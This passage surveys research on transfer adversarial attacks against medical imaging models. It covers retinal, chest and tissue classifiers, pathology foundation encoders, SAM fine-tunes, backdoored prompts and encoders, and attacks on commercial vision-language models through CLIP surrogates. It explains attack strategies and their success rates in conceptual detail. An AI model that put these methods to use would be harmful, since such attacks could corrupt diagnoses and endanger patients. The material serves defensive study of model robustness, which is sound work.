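The strongest attack was on the retinal classifiers, where the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 when surrogate and target had the same architecture and both started from ImageNet weights. Practically every diseased eye then scored lower than every healthy one. At any referral threshold, the network would either miss nearly all the diseased eyes or refer nearly all the healthy ones. A white-box attack could not have lowered the AUC further, even though this attacker never had the target's final weights.

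Starting both models from ImageNet weights also helped the attacker when the architectures differed. The target's AUC on retinal images then fell to 0.24, lower than the 0.44 for two networks with the same architecture and random starting weights. The danger came from the attacker and the developer both choosing ImageNet, because a target that started from ImageNet kept an AUC of 0.80 or more on retinal images when the surrogate had random starting weights.

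Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons for this effect. Networks with the same architecture and initial weights may learn similar features. Networks may also retain some of what they learned from photographs, which would explain why shared pretraining helped attacks transfer even between different architectures. The team also notes that attacks transferred best where pretraining had improved accuracy most. Pretraining raised AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for the retina and 0.03 for the chest. This pattern is only suggestive because the study covered just three tasks.

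Pretraining had the opposite effect on the tissue images. It did not improve the AUC, and attacks between pretrained networks of the same architecture were weaker (0.61) than those between networks with random starting weights (0.41). If the networks retained little from pretraining, that would explain why it did not help the attacker, but not why it made the attack less effective.

The universal perturbations of Hirano's group, which apply the same pattern to every image, hardly transferred between retinal or chest networks, although those networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet. The results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest that an attacker may still succeed by computing a new perturbation for each image.

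### Differences in training data

Earlier studies of black-box attacks on medical models trained the surrogate and target on the same images. An outsider can do this if the developer used only public data, but not if it used a hospital's private archive. Bortsova and colleagues therefore split each collection into two halves, with no patient in both. They trained the target on the first half and each surrogate on the first half, the second half, or 50% of the second half. All the networks in this experiment started from random weights.

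| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | AUC, retina | AUC, chest | AUC, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Same as target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Different, equal number | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Different, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same as target | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Different, equal number | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
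| Different | Different, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, training it on different retinal images from the target's raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56. Halving the number of images raised it to 0.75, so the attack lost most of its effect. On tissue images, using different data raised the AUC from 0.41 to 0.67, but reducing the number of images made no further difference. When the architectures differed, using different data mattered much less for chest and tissue images.

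Private data would probably be a greater obstacle than this experiment suggests. Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so they shared the same cameras, scanners and labelling procedures. A company's private images may differ from public ones in all these respects.

In a further test, the target model learned from only a tenth of the first half of the data, for example 3,906 retinal images, while the surrogate learned from the entire second half. The target resembled a model trained by a hospital or small company with little data of its own.

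| Starting weights of both networks | Architecture | AUC, retina | AUC, chest | AUC, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Same | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Different | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Same | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Different | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Attacks hardly affected small target models that started from random weights. But the retinal model trained this way had an AUC of only 0.61 before any attack, too low for clinical use. Pretraining on ImageNet raised its AUC to 0.88 but also allowed an attack to reduce it to 0.13. On tissue images, pretraining brought no benefit, so a developer could have had both accuracy and resistance by starting from random weights.

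Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to their weights. In their tests, perturbations often became visible before they reached their full effect. An earlier white-box study found medical models easier to attack than models for ordinary photographs, but the attacks in that study needed only tiny changes to the images.

### What this implies for published medical models

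The experiments varied whether the surrogate and the target shared an architecture, starting weights and training data. A developer who publishes a reference model releases its architecture and weights, and sometimes its training data. If a company then fine-tunes this model into a product, an attacker can fine-tune the same model to build a surrogate with the same architecture and starting weights. The results for retinal and chest images suggest that attacks developed on such a surrogate would transfer well to the product.

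Bortsova and colleagues did not test any released clinical model, so applying their results to real products is an inference. Their closest experiment to that situation uses the small target with ImageNet weights, whose developer adapts a public model with a few thousand private images. Attacks from a surrogate of the same architecture cut the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 on retinal images, but only from 0.69 to 0.58 on chest images and from 0.79 to 0.73 on tissue images. The likely effect on a real product therefore depends heavily on the task.

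The comparison could also understate or overstate how well attacks transfer to real products. ImageNet weights come from photographs, so a network has to change a good deal to read X-rays. A company that begins with a published chest X-ray model may need to change it less, and its product may stay closer to the original and to other models built from it. But the attacker in these experiments had tens of thousands of labelled images for the same task. Someone imitating a specialised product may not have such images, even with the published weights.

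It is also hard to say how much a medical release adds to the risk. If a company starts from ImageNet weights, an attacker can download publicly available ImageNet weights too, without needing an open medical model. Measuring the added risk would require comparing attacks from an ImageNet surrogate with attacks from a published medical model against the same product, which Bortsova's group did not do.

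*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a study of ordinary images, supports the concern about shared weights. It reports that, across more than 20,000 comparisons, having a target's public starting model is as useful to an attacker as knowing every detail of how its developers trained it. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of clinical systems to disclose less about the systems' design.

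### Three-dimensional scans and the choice of attack

Many medical models outline organs or tumours instead of naming a disease. They do this by labelling every point in a scan, a task called segmentation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) tested how attacks transfer between six such models on four collections of three-dimensional scans. Two were convolutional networks, which build features from neighbouring points. Two used transformers, which can relate distant parts of a scan, and two used Mamba, a newer design that does this with less computation. The researchers trained all six from scratch on each collection, so surrogate and target had the same data but no shared pretraining.

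Malik and colleagues measured an attack's success by how much it lowered the Dice score, which compares the region a model marks with the region an expert marks. The score is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two regions. If each region contains 100 points and they share 80, the score is 80%. If an attack reduces the overlap to 40 points, the score falls to 40%, and they record a success of 40. They call this an attack success rate, but it is a loss of accuracy in percentage points, not the share of scans on which the attack worked.

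The table shows results for attacks computed on UNet, a widely used convolutional network. The first number in each cell is the fall in UNet's own Dice score, and the second is the average fall across the other five models.

| Scans | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 abdominal CT scans (BTCV) | 26.2 / 3.4 | 43.7 / 1.3 | 56.2 / 43.4 |
| 1,112 abdominal CT scans (AbdomenCT-1k) | 29.9 / 6.4 | 47.7 / 2.9 | 55.9 / 49.1 |
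| 150 heart MRI scans (ACDC) | 30.0 / 3.7 | 64.1 / 2.0 | 35.7 / 23.3 |
| 524 head and neck scans (Hecktor) | 30.1 / 12.7 | 39.8 / 5.7 | 29.6 / 8.4 |

PGD damaged UNet badly but hardly affected the other models. On the smaller set of abdominal scans, it reduced their scores by 1.3 points, compared with an average of 0.7 points for random noise. FGSM did less damage to UNet but transferred better. Malik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with PGD adapting more closely at each step to peculiarities of the surrogate that other models do not share. Bortsova and colleagues had found a similar difference on retinal images, where FGSM reduced the AUC to 0.44 and PGD to 0.56, averaged over both architectures with random starting weights.

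VAFA, the Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack, transferred far better on three of the four collections. It breaks small blocks of a scan into wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to fine detail, and removes some of this information. On abdominal scans, the other models lost nearly as much accuracy as UNet itself. The researchers separated the attack's components and found that most of the damage came from the broad patterns. Models of different designs may all depend on these patterns, though Malik and colleagues do not explain why the attack transfers.

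The comparison is not entirely equal, because FGSM and PGD could change each point by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, whereas VAFA is limited in how much information it may remove. By a measure designed to approximate human perception, VAFA generally changed the scans less than the pixel attacks did, except in the heart scans. The researchers do not report a test with radiologists.

No attack transferred strongly on the head and neck scans, which contain tumours, but the choice of surrogate still mattered. PGD attacks computed on SwinUNETR, a model that combines transformer and convolutional parts, reduced the other models' scores by 15.9 points, compared with 5.7 for those computed on UNet. SwinUNETR was also the best surrogate on both abdominal collections. Malik and colleagues suggest that its mixed design helps its attacks transfer to both types of network.

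Other researchers try to improve transfer by targeting the part of the image that matters for diagnosis. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters only the lesion in a photograph of the skin or retina. One network outlines the lesion and another generates a perturbation inside it. The second network is trained to disrupt the features that contribute most to the surrogate's decision, while a separate loss term limits damage to the image's texture. Models that diagnose the same disease probably rely on many of the same features, so disrupting them in one model may disrupt them in another. Li and colleagues report better transfer than with existing methods.

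Given these results, it is risky to conclude that a model is safe just because standard PGD attacks do not transfer to it. Testing the segmentation models only with PGD would have missed nearly all of their vulnerability on abdominal scans.

### A study of models without medical training

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of transfer on medical images, but it is much less informative than its size suggests. It tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, surrogate, target, attack and perturbation budget, using tissue, skin, retinal and chest images and seven well-known networks. Attacks on one transformer misled another in 91.1% to 93.4% of cases on average, and Curl and colleagues warn that someone with access to a single transformer could attack others with similar success. The rates between convolutional networks were 72% to 82%.

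However, they ran all seven networks with their ImageNet weights, without fine-tuning them on medical images. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to recognise categories such as animals and household objects, so the unmodified networks have no output for melanoma or pneumonia. The paper does not explain how the researchers matched the outputs to diagnoses. Even if they gave each network a new final layer with the right number of classes, that layer would have had no medical training, so the networks cannot have made reliable diagnoses before the attack.

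This problem is serious because the researchers define the success rate as the share of images that a model misclassifies after the perturbation, including those it already misclassified, and they give no accuracy for unaltered images. If a model guessed at random among the seven types of skin lesion, with equal numbers of each, it would be wrong 86% of the time, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 86%.

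The results fit this explanation. When Curl and colleagues increased the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the transfer rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. Six different attacks, from single-step FGSM to more elaborate methods, all had transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. In the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, raising the budget sixfold reduced the AUC of retinal classifiers under PGD from 0.72 to 0.34. On the chest X-rays, Curl and colleagues report a rate of 100% for every transformer under both direct and transferred attacks, as one would expect if the models had never given a correct answer.

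Most of the recorded successes were probably errors the models would have made anyway. That is a more likely explanation for the flat rates than the one Curl and colleagues give, that an attack's success has little to do with the size of its perturbation. The attacks did have some effect, since direct attacks had higher success rates than transferred ones. The paper is right that researchers should report how visible a perturbation is alongside its success rate. But its figures do not measure how often attacks transfer between models that can diagnose disease.

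### Which similarities matter most

A better-designed study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, September 2026), did not use medical images. The researchers trained 60 models to recognise manipulated images of faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training data. This gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target. They counted an attack as successful only if the target had classified the image correctly before the attack.

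To isolate the effect of one feature, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that differed in that feature and matched in the others, using two attacks with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the image while computing the perturbation, so that the result does not depend on exact pixel positions. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate.

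| Feature shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four similarities helped attacks transfer, but their relative importance depended on the attack. The exact architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for CW-EOT. This agrees with the retinal and chest results of Bortsova and colleagues. It also suggests that fine-tuning does not remove weaknesses a model inherits from its starting weights. Mamede and colleagues therefore consider public pretrained models relevant to the security of secret ones.

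Averaged over all surrogates, the success rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. But the average rate rose to 96.4% when the researchers counted an image as vulnerable if any attack from any other model in the collection worked on it. It was still 64.5% after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or had learned from all of the target's manipulated training images.

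These higher figures are an upper limit. To reach them, an attacker would need dozens of surrogates and some way to learn which altered images had worked, for example by querying the target. The stricter test also allowed surrogates with the same pretraining as the target. An attacker who gets only one attempt cannot count on such rates, but can improve the odds by choosing a surrogate that resembles the target. Someone who knows which open model a product came from can choose especially well. Each additional open model for the same task gives attackers another surrogate to try.

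Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Many of the detectors also performed poorly on types of manipulation that were not in their training data. The study's percentages may not be the same for X-rays or tissue slides.

Medical studies that test only one surrogate may underestimate how well attacks transfer. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested a transformer that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells, which they had compressed to run on portable microscopes. Its accuracy was 97.9% on unaltered images. A direct PGD attack reduced this to 0%, while attacks computed on MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, left it at 81%. Hasan and colleagues describe the transformer as resistant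 to transferred attacks, but they tested only one surrogate, which had a very different design. A published transformer with the same starting weights might produce much stronger attacks.

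## Experiments on published encoders that many systems share

In the transfer experiments, the surrogate and target shared at most their starting weights. But if a company builds its product on a published encoder without changing the encoder's weights, an attacker who downloads the encoder has an exact copy of most of the product.

The simplest way to build such a product is linear probing, in which developers train only one new layer on the frozen encoder's features. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that good results on well-curated test images may hide weaknesses that appear in real clinics. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), radiology researchers ran 78,468 chest X-rays through each of four frozen encoders and trained only a small predictor and classifier on the features.

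Most published pathology encoders are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) list their uses as diagnosis and the prediction of molecular changes in a tumour and of patient outcomes. According to *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), biomedical foundation models are entering clinical validation. Two hospitals that use the same encoder for different tasks also share its weaknesses.

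### Attacking the features instead of the diagnosis

Let E be the published encoder and F the private classifier that a company trained on E's features. For an image x, the product computes the features E(x) and then the diagnosis F(E(x)). The attacker has E but knows nothing about F, and may not know which disease the product looks for. But they can search for a small perturbation δ that moves E(x + δ) far away from E(x). The company trained F on the features of ordinary images, so F may well give a wrong answer on features unlike those.

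One way to measure how far an attack has moved an image's features is the cosine of the angle between the original and altered features, which falls from 1 towards −1 as they turn away from each other. For example, if an encoder produces only two features, v₁ and v₂, a tissue image might have the values (0.8, 0.6). One hospital's classifier computes 2v₁ − v₂ and reports a tumour if the result is above zero. Another hospital's computes v₁ + 3v₂ and reports a mutation if the result is above zero. The scores are 1.0 and 2.6, so both classifiers report a positive result. If an attack moves the features to (−0.6, 0.8), at a cosine of 0, the tumour score falls to −2.0 and the first hospital misses the tumour. The mutation score is still 1.8, so the second hospital's result does not change. If the attack moves the features to (−0.8, −0.6), at a cosine of −1, both scores change sign, as would the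 score of any other classifier that only multiplies the features by weights and adds them up.

The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the task, but an attacker who doesn't know it can't be sure that a particular product will make an error and can't choose which error it makes.

### A universal pattern for pathology encoders

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested this approach in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They looked for one fixed pattern that would disrupt an encoder's features on almost any tissue image. In simplified form, they chose the pattern δ to minimise

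average over sample images of cos( E(x), E(x + δ) )

with no pixel value changing by more than ε. They used a version of PGD, the multi-step gradient method, and needed no diagnoses or classifier for the calculation.

They computed their main pattern using UNI2-h, Mahmood Lab's gated pathology encoder, and 900 image patches of colon cancer and normal tissue, each 224 × 224 pixels. This took about 13 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. Using 100,000 patches brought no significant improvement, so an attacker would not need a large archive of slides.

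The UCLA team also wanted the pattern to work on encoders that it had not used in the calculation. PGD can adapt too closely to its surrogate, as the tests on three-dimensional scans showed, so the team took two measures to limit this when it computed the gradients. Random masking left out randomly chosen parts. Attention dropping reduced the influence of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates different parts of an image to one another. Attention works differently in each encoder, so an attack that exploits it in one may have no effect on another's. When the team removed both measures, the pattern did more damage to the encoder it came from and less to the others.

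Step size involved a similar trade-off. Larger steps always made the pattern more effective against UNI2-h, but its effect on other encoders peaked at an intermediate step size.

### Results on seven encoders

To measure the damage, the UCLA team trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features to sort patches into nine types of tissue, such as fat, mucus and tumour. It then added the pattern to patches from 50 patients whose images were not used in the training. Random guessing among the nine types would be right about 11% of the time.

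| Encoder | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy with the UNI2-h pattern | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.37% | 12.27% | 85.1 |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% | 71.7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% | 47.7 |

Under attack, the classifier on UNI2-h did hardly better than guessing. UNI2-h's features for the nine tissue types normally form separate clusters, but the attack collapsed them into one tight cluster, so the classifier could barely tell the types apart. The researchers computed the pattern without using Virchow2 or Prov-GigaPath, yet accuracy fell 84% as much with Virchow2 as with UNI2-h, and 56% as much with Prov-GigaPath. The pattern also reduced accuracy with four other encoders. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on any of the seven encoders.

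These patterns transferred far better than the universal perturbations from Hirano's group, which had little effect on other retinal or chest networks. The UCLA team believes that independently trained pathology encoders learn to represent tissue in similar ways, and that its patterns exploit this similarity.

But all seven encoders are also transformers, which first cut an image into small square patches, usually 14 pixels wide in this study. The pattern often has a visible grid that lines up with these patches, so it may exploit the way the encoders cut up an image as well as what they have learned about tissue. The encoders also aren't all independent, since three come from Bioptimus and two from Paige. Testing the attack on encoders with a different patch size, or on convolutional networks, would help to separate these explanations. The researchers expect it to work on both but leave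 convolutional networks to future work.

The pattern was much weaker on other kinds of tissue. The team tested it on images of six tumour types, including bladder, kidney and cervical cancer, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. Accuracy fell by about 20% across the encoders, compared with 85 percentage points for UNI2-h on colon tissue. This is still a serious loss for a pattern computed without any TCGA images. An attacker who knows which organ a product examines could probably cause a larger drop by computing the pattern from images of that organ.

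An attacker may not know which encoder a product contains, so the UCLA team also computed patterns on several encoders at once, switching at random to another one every eight steps. The encoders used to compute a pattern always suffered the largest losses. As the group grew, the pattern did less damage to each of its members but affected outside encoders more broadly and evenly. An attacker who knows the encoder would therefore do more damage by targeting it alone, but one who has to guess may do better with several.

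### What the attacker gains from knowing more

For comparison, the same researchers gave the attacker access to the classifier on UNI2-h and computed one pattern for each image or one for each tissue type.

| Pattern | What the attacker needs | Accuracy on the images used to compute it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each image | That exact image, its label and the classifier | 0.00% | 95.00% |
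| One for each tissue type | Sample images of that type and the classifier | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for all images | Sample images only | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The figures in the second row are for the tissue type under attack. Someone who wants to change one patient's result and already has the digital image would use the first method, which worked on all the selected images but is useless for other patients. Someone who wants to disrupt a whole laboratory would use the third method.

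The universal pattern spread the classifier's confidence over many wrong types of tissue instead of favouring one, so it causes errors without controlling which ones. It might make one product classify a tumour as mucus and another classify it as muscle. It therefore suits sabotage better than fraud, where the attacker usually wants a particular answer.

### Limits of the pathology experiment

In these tests, each pixel value could change by up to 20 of the 255 brightness levels, eight times the change that Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle on tissue images. The UCLA researchers say the altered patches look almost identical to the originals, but they report no blinded test with pathologists. Smaller changes did less damage, and larger ones made the noise easier to see.

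The researchers also added the noise digitally, to patches that were already the right size. Clinical software receives a whole slide and cuts it into patches, so an attacker would have to line the noise up with those cuts or find a noise pattern that works wherever they fall. The experiments used linear classifiers on frozen features to name the tissue in a patch, which is a much smaller task than diagnosing a patient.

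The team showed that a pattern from one published encoder can badly damage the features of several others. It argues that its results show even proprietary, regulated diagnostic systems are vulnerable to attackers who have no access to the model, but it did not test any such system. The results do make the risk to a product that contains one of these encoders plausible enough to be worth testing.

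### From patches to whole slides

In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked three published models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, by altering just one of the thousands of patches in a digital slide. Each model has an encoder, which turns every patch into features, and an aggregator, which combines these into one list of features for the slide. The attacker had the weights of both parts but did not know the task or the final classifier.

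If the aggregator averaged the features of 1,000 patches, a change to one patch would move the average by only a thousandth as much. A single patch can matter more if the aggregator gives it more weight than the rest. A cancer detector has good reason to do this, because one small tumour makes a slide cancerous. But unequal weighting could let an attacker make an unimportant patch look important. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the encoder or the aggregator contributes more to the weakness.

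The researchers picked one patch at random from each slide, about 0.1% of the slide's patches, and allowed each pixel to change by up to four brightness levels. They then used FGSM and three other methods to push the slide's features as far as possible from their original values. The table shows the accuracy of small classifiers on those features before and after the FGSM attack.

| Model | Tumour detection (2 classes) | Type of lung cancer (2 classes) | Type of brain tumour (12 classes) |
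|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.31% → 51.34% | 93.14% → 92.27% | 90.58% → 86.04% |
| PRISM | 95.30% → 45.39% | 93.06% → 54.51% | 89.90% → 28.25% |
| TITAN | 98.32% → 41.78% | 96.18% → 85.33% | 95.89% → 66.61% |

The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 20%, but some losses in the results exceed 60 percentage points. Some models are much harder to attack. CHIEF, for example, lost less than five points on every task except tumour detection.

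Most of the errors in tumour detection were probably false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on normal slides than on cancerous ones, which fits a detector that reports cancer if it finds one suspicious patch. About 40% of the slides in their dataset, Camelyon16, contain a tumour, so a model that called every slide cancerous would have an accuracy of about 40%, close to TITAN's result. Hiding a tumour was harder, but the attack sometimes did so even when the altered patch contained no cancer.

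This experiment supports the UCLA team's expectation that damage to patches can affect the diagnosis of a whole slide. However, the attack was direct, and Liu and colleagues did not test perturbations made using one of the three models on another.

### Encoders that a company has fine-tuned

Some companies fine-tune the encoder itself. The attacker then has only the weights from before fine-tuning, so the gradients they compute differ slightly from those of the company's model.

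A network's gradient is a product of the gradients of its layers, so small changes to several layers can compound. For example, if a network has two layers with gradients of 2 and 3, the product is 6, and the attacker brightens a pixel to raise the loss. If fine-tuning changes the gradients to 1.8 and 2.5, the product is 4.5 and brightening the pixel still raises the loss, but if it changes them to 2 and −1, the product is −2 and brightening the pixel lowers the loss.

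In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed an attack that allows for the unknown changes made by fine-tuning. They started from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in ordinary photographs. While computing the perturbation, they added random noise to represent how fine-tuning might have altered each layer. A perturbation that works despite this noise is more likely to work on the real product. They also began each attack from a universal pattern computed from 20,000 ordinary images.

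One target was a medical version of SAM that outlines 13 organs in abdominal CT images. Its developers had fine-tuned the encoder with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged. They had fully retrained the part that draws the outlines. The attacker had no medical training data and used only the public SAM. With a budget of 10 brightness levels, a standard multi-step attack cut the medical model's Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, from 81.88 to 40.83. The new attack cut it to 5.22, meaning the model hardly found the organs.

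Almost all of the improvement came from the noise, which on its own brought the score down to 6.34. The universal starting pattern on its own only brought it down to 37.54. Xia and colleagues had much less room to improve on the standard attack for hidden objects in photographs, where the target's images resembled SAM's training data and the standard attack already transferred well. A weak result with a standard attack is therefore poor evidence that a fine-tuned medical model is safe.

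The public model in this experiment was a general-purpose model, so a hospital that builds on SAM faces this risk whether or not anyone publishes medical weights.

### General work on attacks that survive fine-tuning

Researchers outside medicine call these perturbations downstream-agnostic adversarial examples, because the attacker does not know the downstream task, the one the encoder will later be used for. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) assume that such attacks still work after fine-tuning and propose a way to harden the encoder against them. They tested the method on everyday images such as animals, road signs and house numbers.

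A related paper, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker can choose which wrong class a classifier assigns. The attacker picks a "threat image" and trains a second network to alter other images so that the encoder gives them nearly the same features as the threat image. Any classifier built on that encoder should then put the altered images in the threat image's class. In principle, someone could use a threat image of healthy tissue to have tumours classified as healthy, without seeing the classifier.

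When the user fine-tuned the encoder along with the classifier, the attack still produced the intended class in 84% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the encoder. Lei and colleagues explain that fine-tuning hardly changes an encoder that has already learned its features well. However, the encoders came from a public library and had been trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers fine-tuned them on STL10, which shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR10, so fine-tuning had little to change. An encoder adapted from photographs to CT scans, or from one hospital's slides to another's, may change more.

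In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call SAM a "single-point risk" for the many systems that use it. They attacked versions of SAM with an unchanged encoder, versions with small trained additions and fully fine-tuned versions. They mention medical segmentation as a use of SAM, but their tests involved shadows, camouflaged objects, roads and everyday scenes.

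Among these studies of fine-tuned encoders, only the one by Xia and colleagues included a medical task, and its target kept SAM's original weights beneath the LoRA additions. None used a published medical encoder to attack a product whose developers had retrained every layer. Bortsova and colleagues came closer to that case, because their pretrained retinal networks remained vulnerable after full fine-tuning, but their attacker had access to labelled images for the same task.

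Successive versions of a model can be more alike than a model and its fine-tuned descendant. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes altered images that make an AI system take an attacker's chosen action on a website. Images computed on Phi-3 Vision, a small open model from Microsoft, worked on its successor Phi-3.5 Vision in 88.3% of cases. Between model families, the rate was 4.5% to 23.8%.

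This matters for MedGemma because version 1.5 contains the same frozen image encoder as version 1. If both versions prepare the image in the same way, a perturbation that displaces the encoder's features in version 1 will displace them identically in version 1.5. Google retrained the part that writes the answer, so the text may differ. A company that updates its product from version 1 to version 1.5 should not expect the update to remove weaknesses in the encoder.

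### Hidden triggers in shared components

An attacker can also tamper with a component before others download it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an image contains a secret trigger, then gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in learned prompts, which are short lists of numbers that adapt a medical model to a task without changing its weights. Developers can share these prompts online. The trigger combined faint noise with a small patch in the corner of the image. Across four medical models and six collections of X-rays and tissue images, it produced the chosen answer in 82% to 100% of cases, and accuracy on images without the trigger usually stayed close to that of a clean prompt. Prompts and triggers made for MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, but transfer in the opposite direction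 was much weaker. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in an image encoder's weights that becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the encoder, and includes a test on tissue images from a hospital absent from the fine-tuning data. Both attacks require the victim to install a component that the attacker has altered. A hospital can largely avoid this by getting every component from a developer it trusts and checking that the files are unchanged. These precautions do not protect against transfer attacks, which exploit weaknesses already present in the genuine model.

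## Experiments against commercial vision-language models

The targets in the earlier experiments were published models or models the researchers had trained themselves. But a clinic may send its scans to a commercial vision-language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, whose maker keeps the weights and design secret. An attacker then has to rely on transfer from open models.

### How a vision-language model reads a scan

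A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in text. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical model into three parts. An encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into features. A projector converts these features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the request, such as "Describe the abnormalities in this scan", and writes its answer one word fragment at a time.

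In this design, the language model receives the scan only as features from the encoder, so an attack on the encoder can mislead the language model just as it can mislead a small classifier. The attacker also does not need to compute gradients through the much larger language model.

The usual surrogates are CLIP encoders, which OpenAI and others have published. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. An attacker can therefore describe the target in words. Suppose the caption "normal chest" has the features (1, 0), "pneumonia" has (0, 1), and a scan has (0.8, 0.6). The scan's cosine similarity is 0.8 with "normal chest" and 0.6 with "pneumonia". If a perturbation moves the scan's features to (0.6, 0.8), "pneumonia" becomes the better match.

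According to Zhang and colleagues, such an attack works on another model only if the perturbation also changes the features that the target's own encoder computes, and changes them enough to alter the text.

Some evidence suggests that the first condition holds. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP with the encoders of two open vision-language models on 1,000 captioned photographs. The encoders organised the images similarly in their late layers, and some layers before the last matched better than the last ones.

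However, models often rely on different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of the patches that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They found that 11% of the patches in either set were in both. This is no better than chance, since two random sets of 20 patches from an image of 100 would share four on average, out of the 36 they cover together. The overlap with LLaVA rose to 22% when they used CLIP to find the patches most relevant to a caption of the image. They therefore advise concentrating an attack on the objects that a caption would mention. They also found that changes to the background transferred poorly.

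### An attack hidden in the background of a scan

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called MedFocusLeak on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images. The attack changes only the background, so that the part a doctor examines stays intact.

The researchers first had a GPT-4 model create a false finding by changing a few words of the correct one, for example "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". They wrote the false finding on a blank white image and optimised the image and text together to get a set of target features. They then used MedSAM, an open model that outlines structures in medical images, to mark the diagnostic region, and chose ten large square patches outside it. Over 300 steps, they changed the pixels in these patches by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels to bring the medical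 image's features closer to the target features. They computed the gradients on four CLIP encoders, three from OpenAI and one from the open-data organisation LAION.

A second term in the calculation draws the model's attention away from the diagnostic region. If F is the attention on that region and B the attention on the altered background, the attack tries to reduce

log F − log B

This term equals 1.39 when 80% of the attention is on the diagnostic region and 20% is on the background, and −1.39 when the shares are reversed. Without the term, a score for how far the attack changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's findings fell from 0.46 to 0.27. The drop is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that background changes alone have little effect.

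### What the scores measure

Ghosh and colleagues had a GPT-4 model compare each finding before and after the attack and rate the change from 0 to 1. They also used a medical version of CLIP to measure how similar the two images were, and combined the two numbers into one score. They did not report how often the models gave a wrong diagnosis. Their formula for the combined score is a geometric mean, the square root of the product, but the main results match the product itself. On InternVL, for example, 0.79 × 0.85 gives the reported 0.67, while the geometric mean would be 0.82.

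| Target | Type | Change in the finding | Combined score | Best earlier attack, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | Open, general | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
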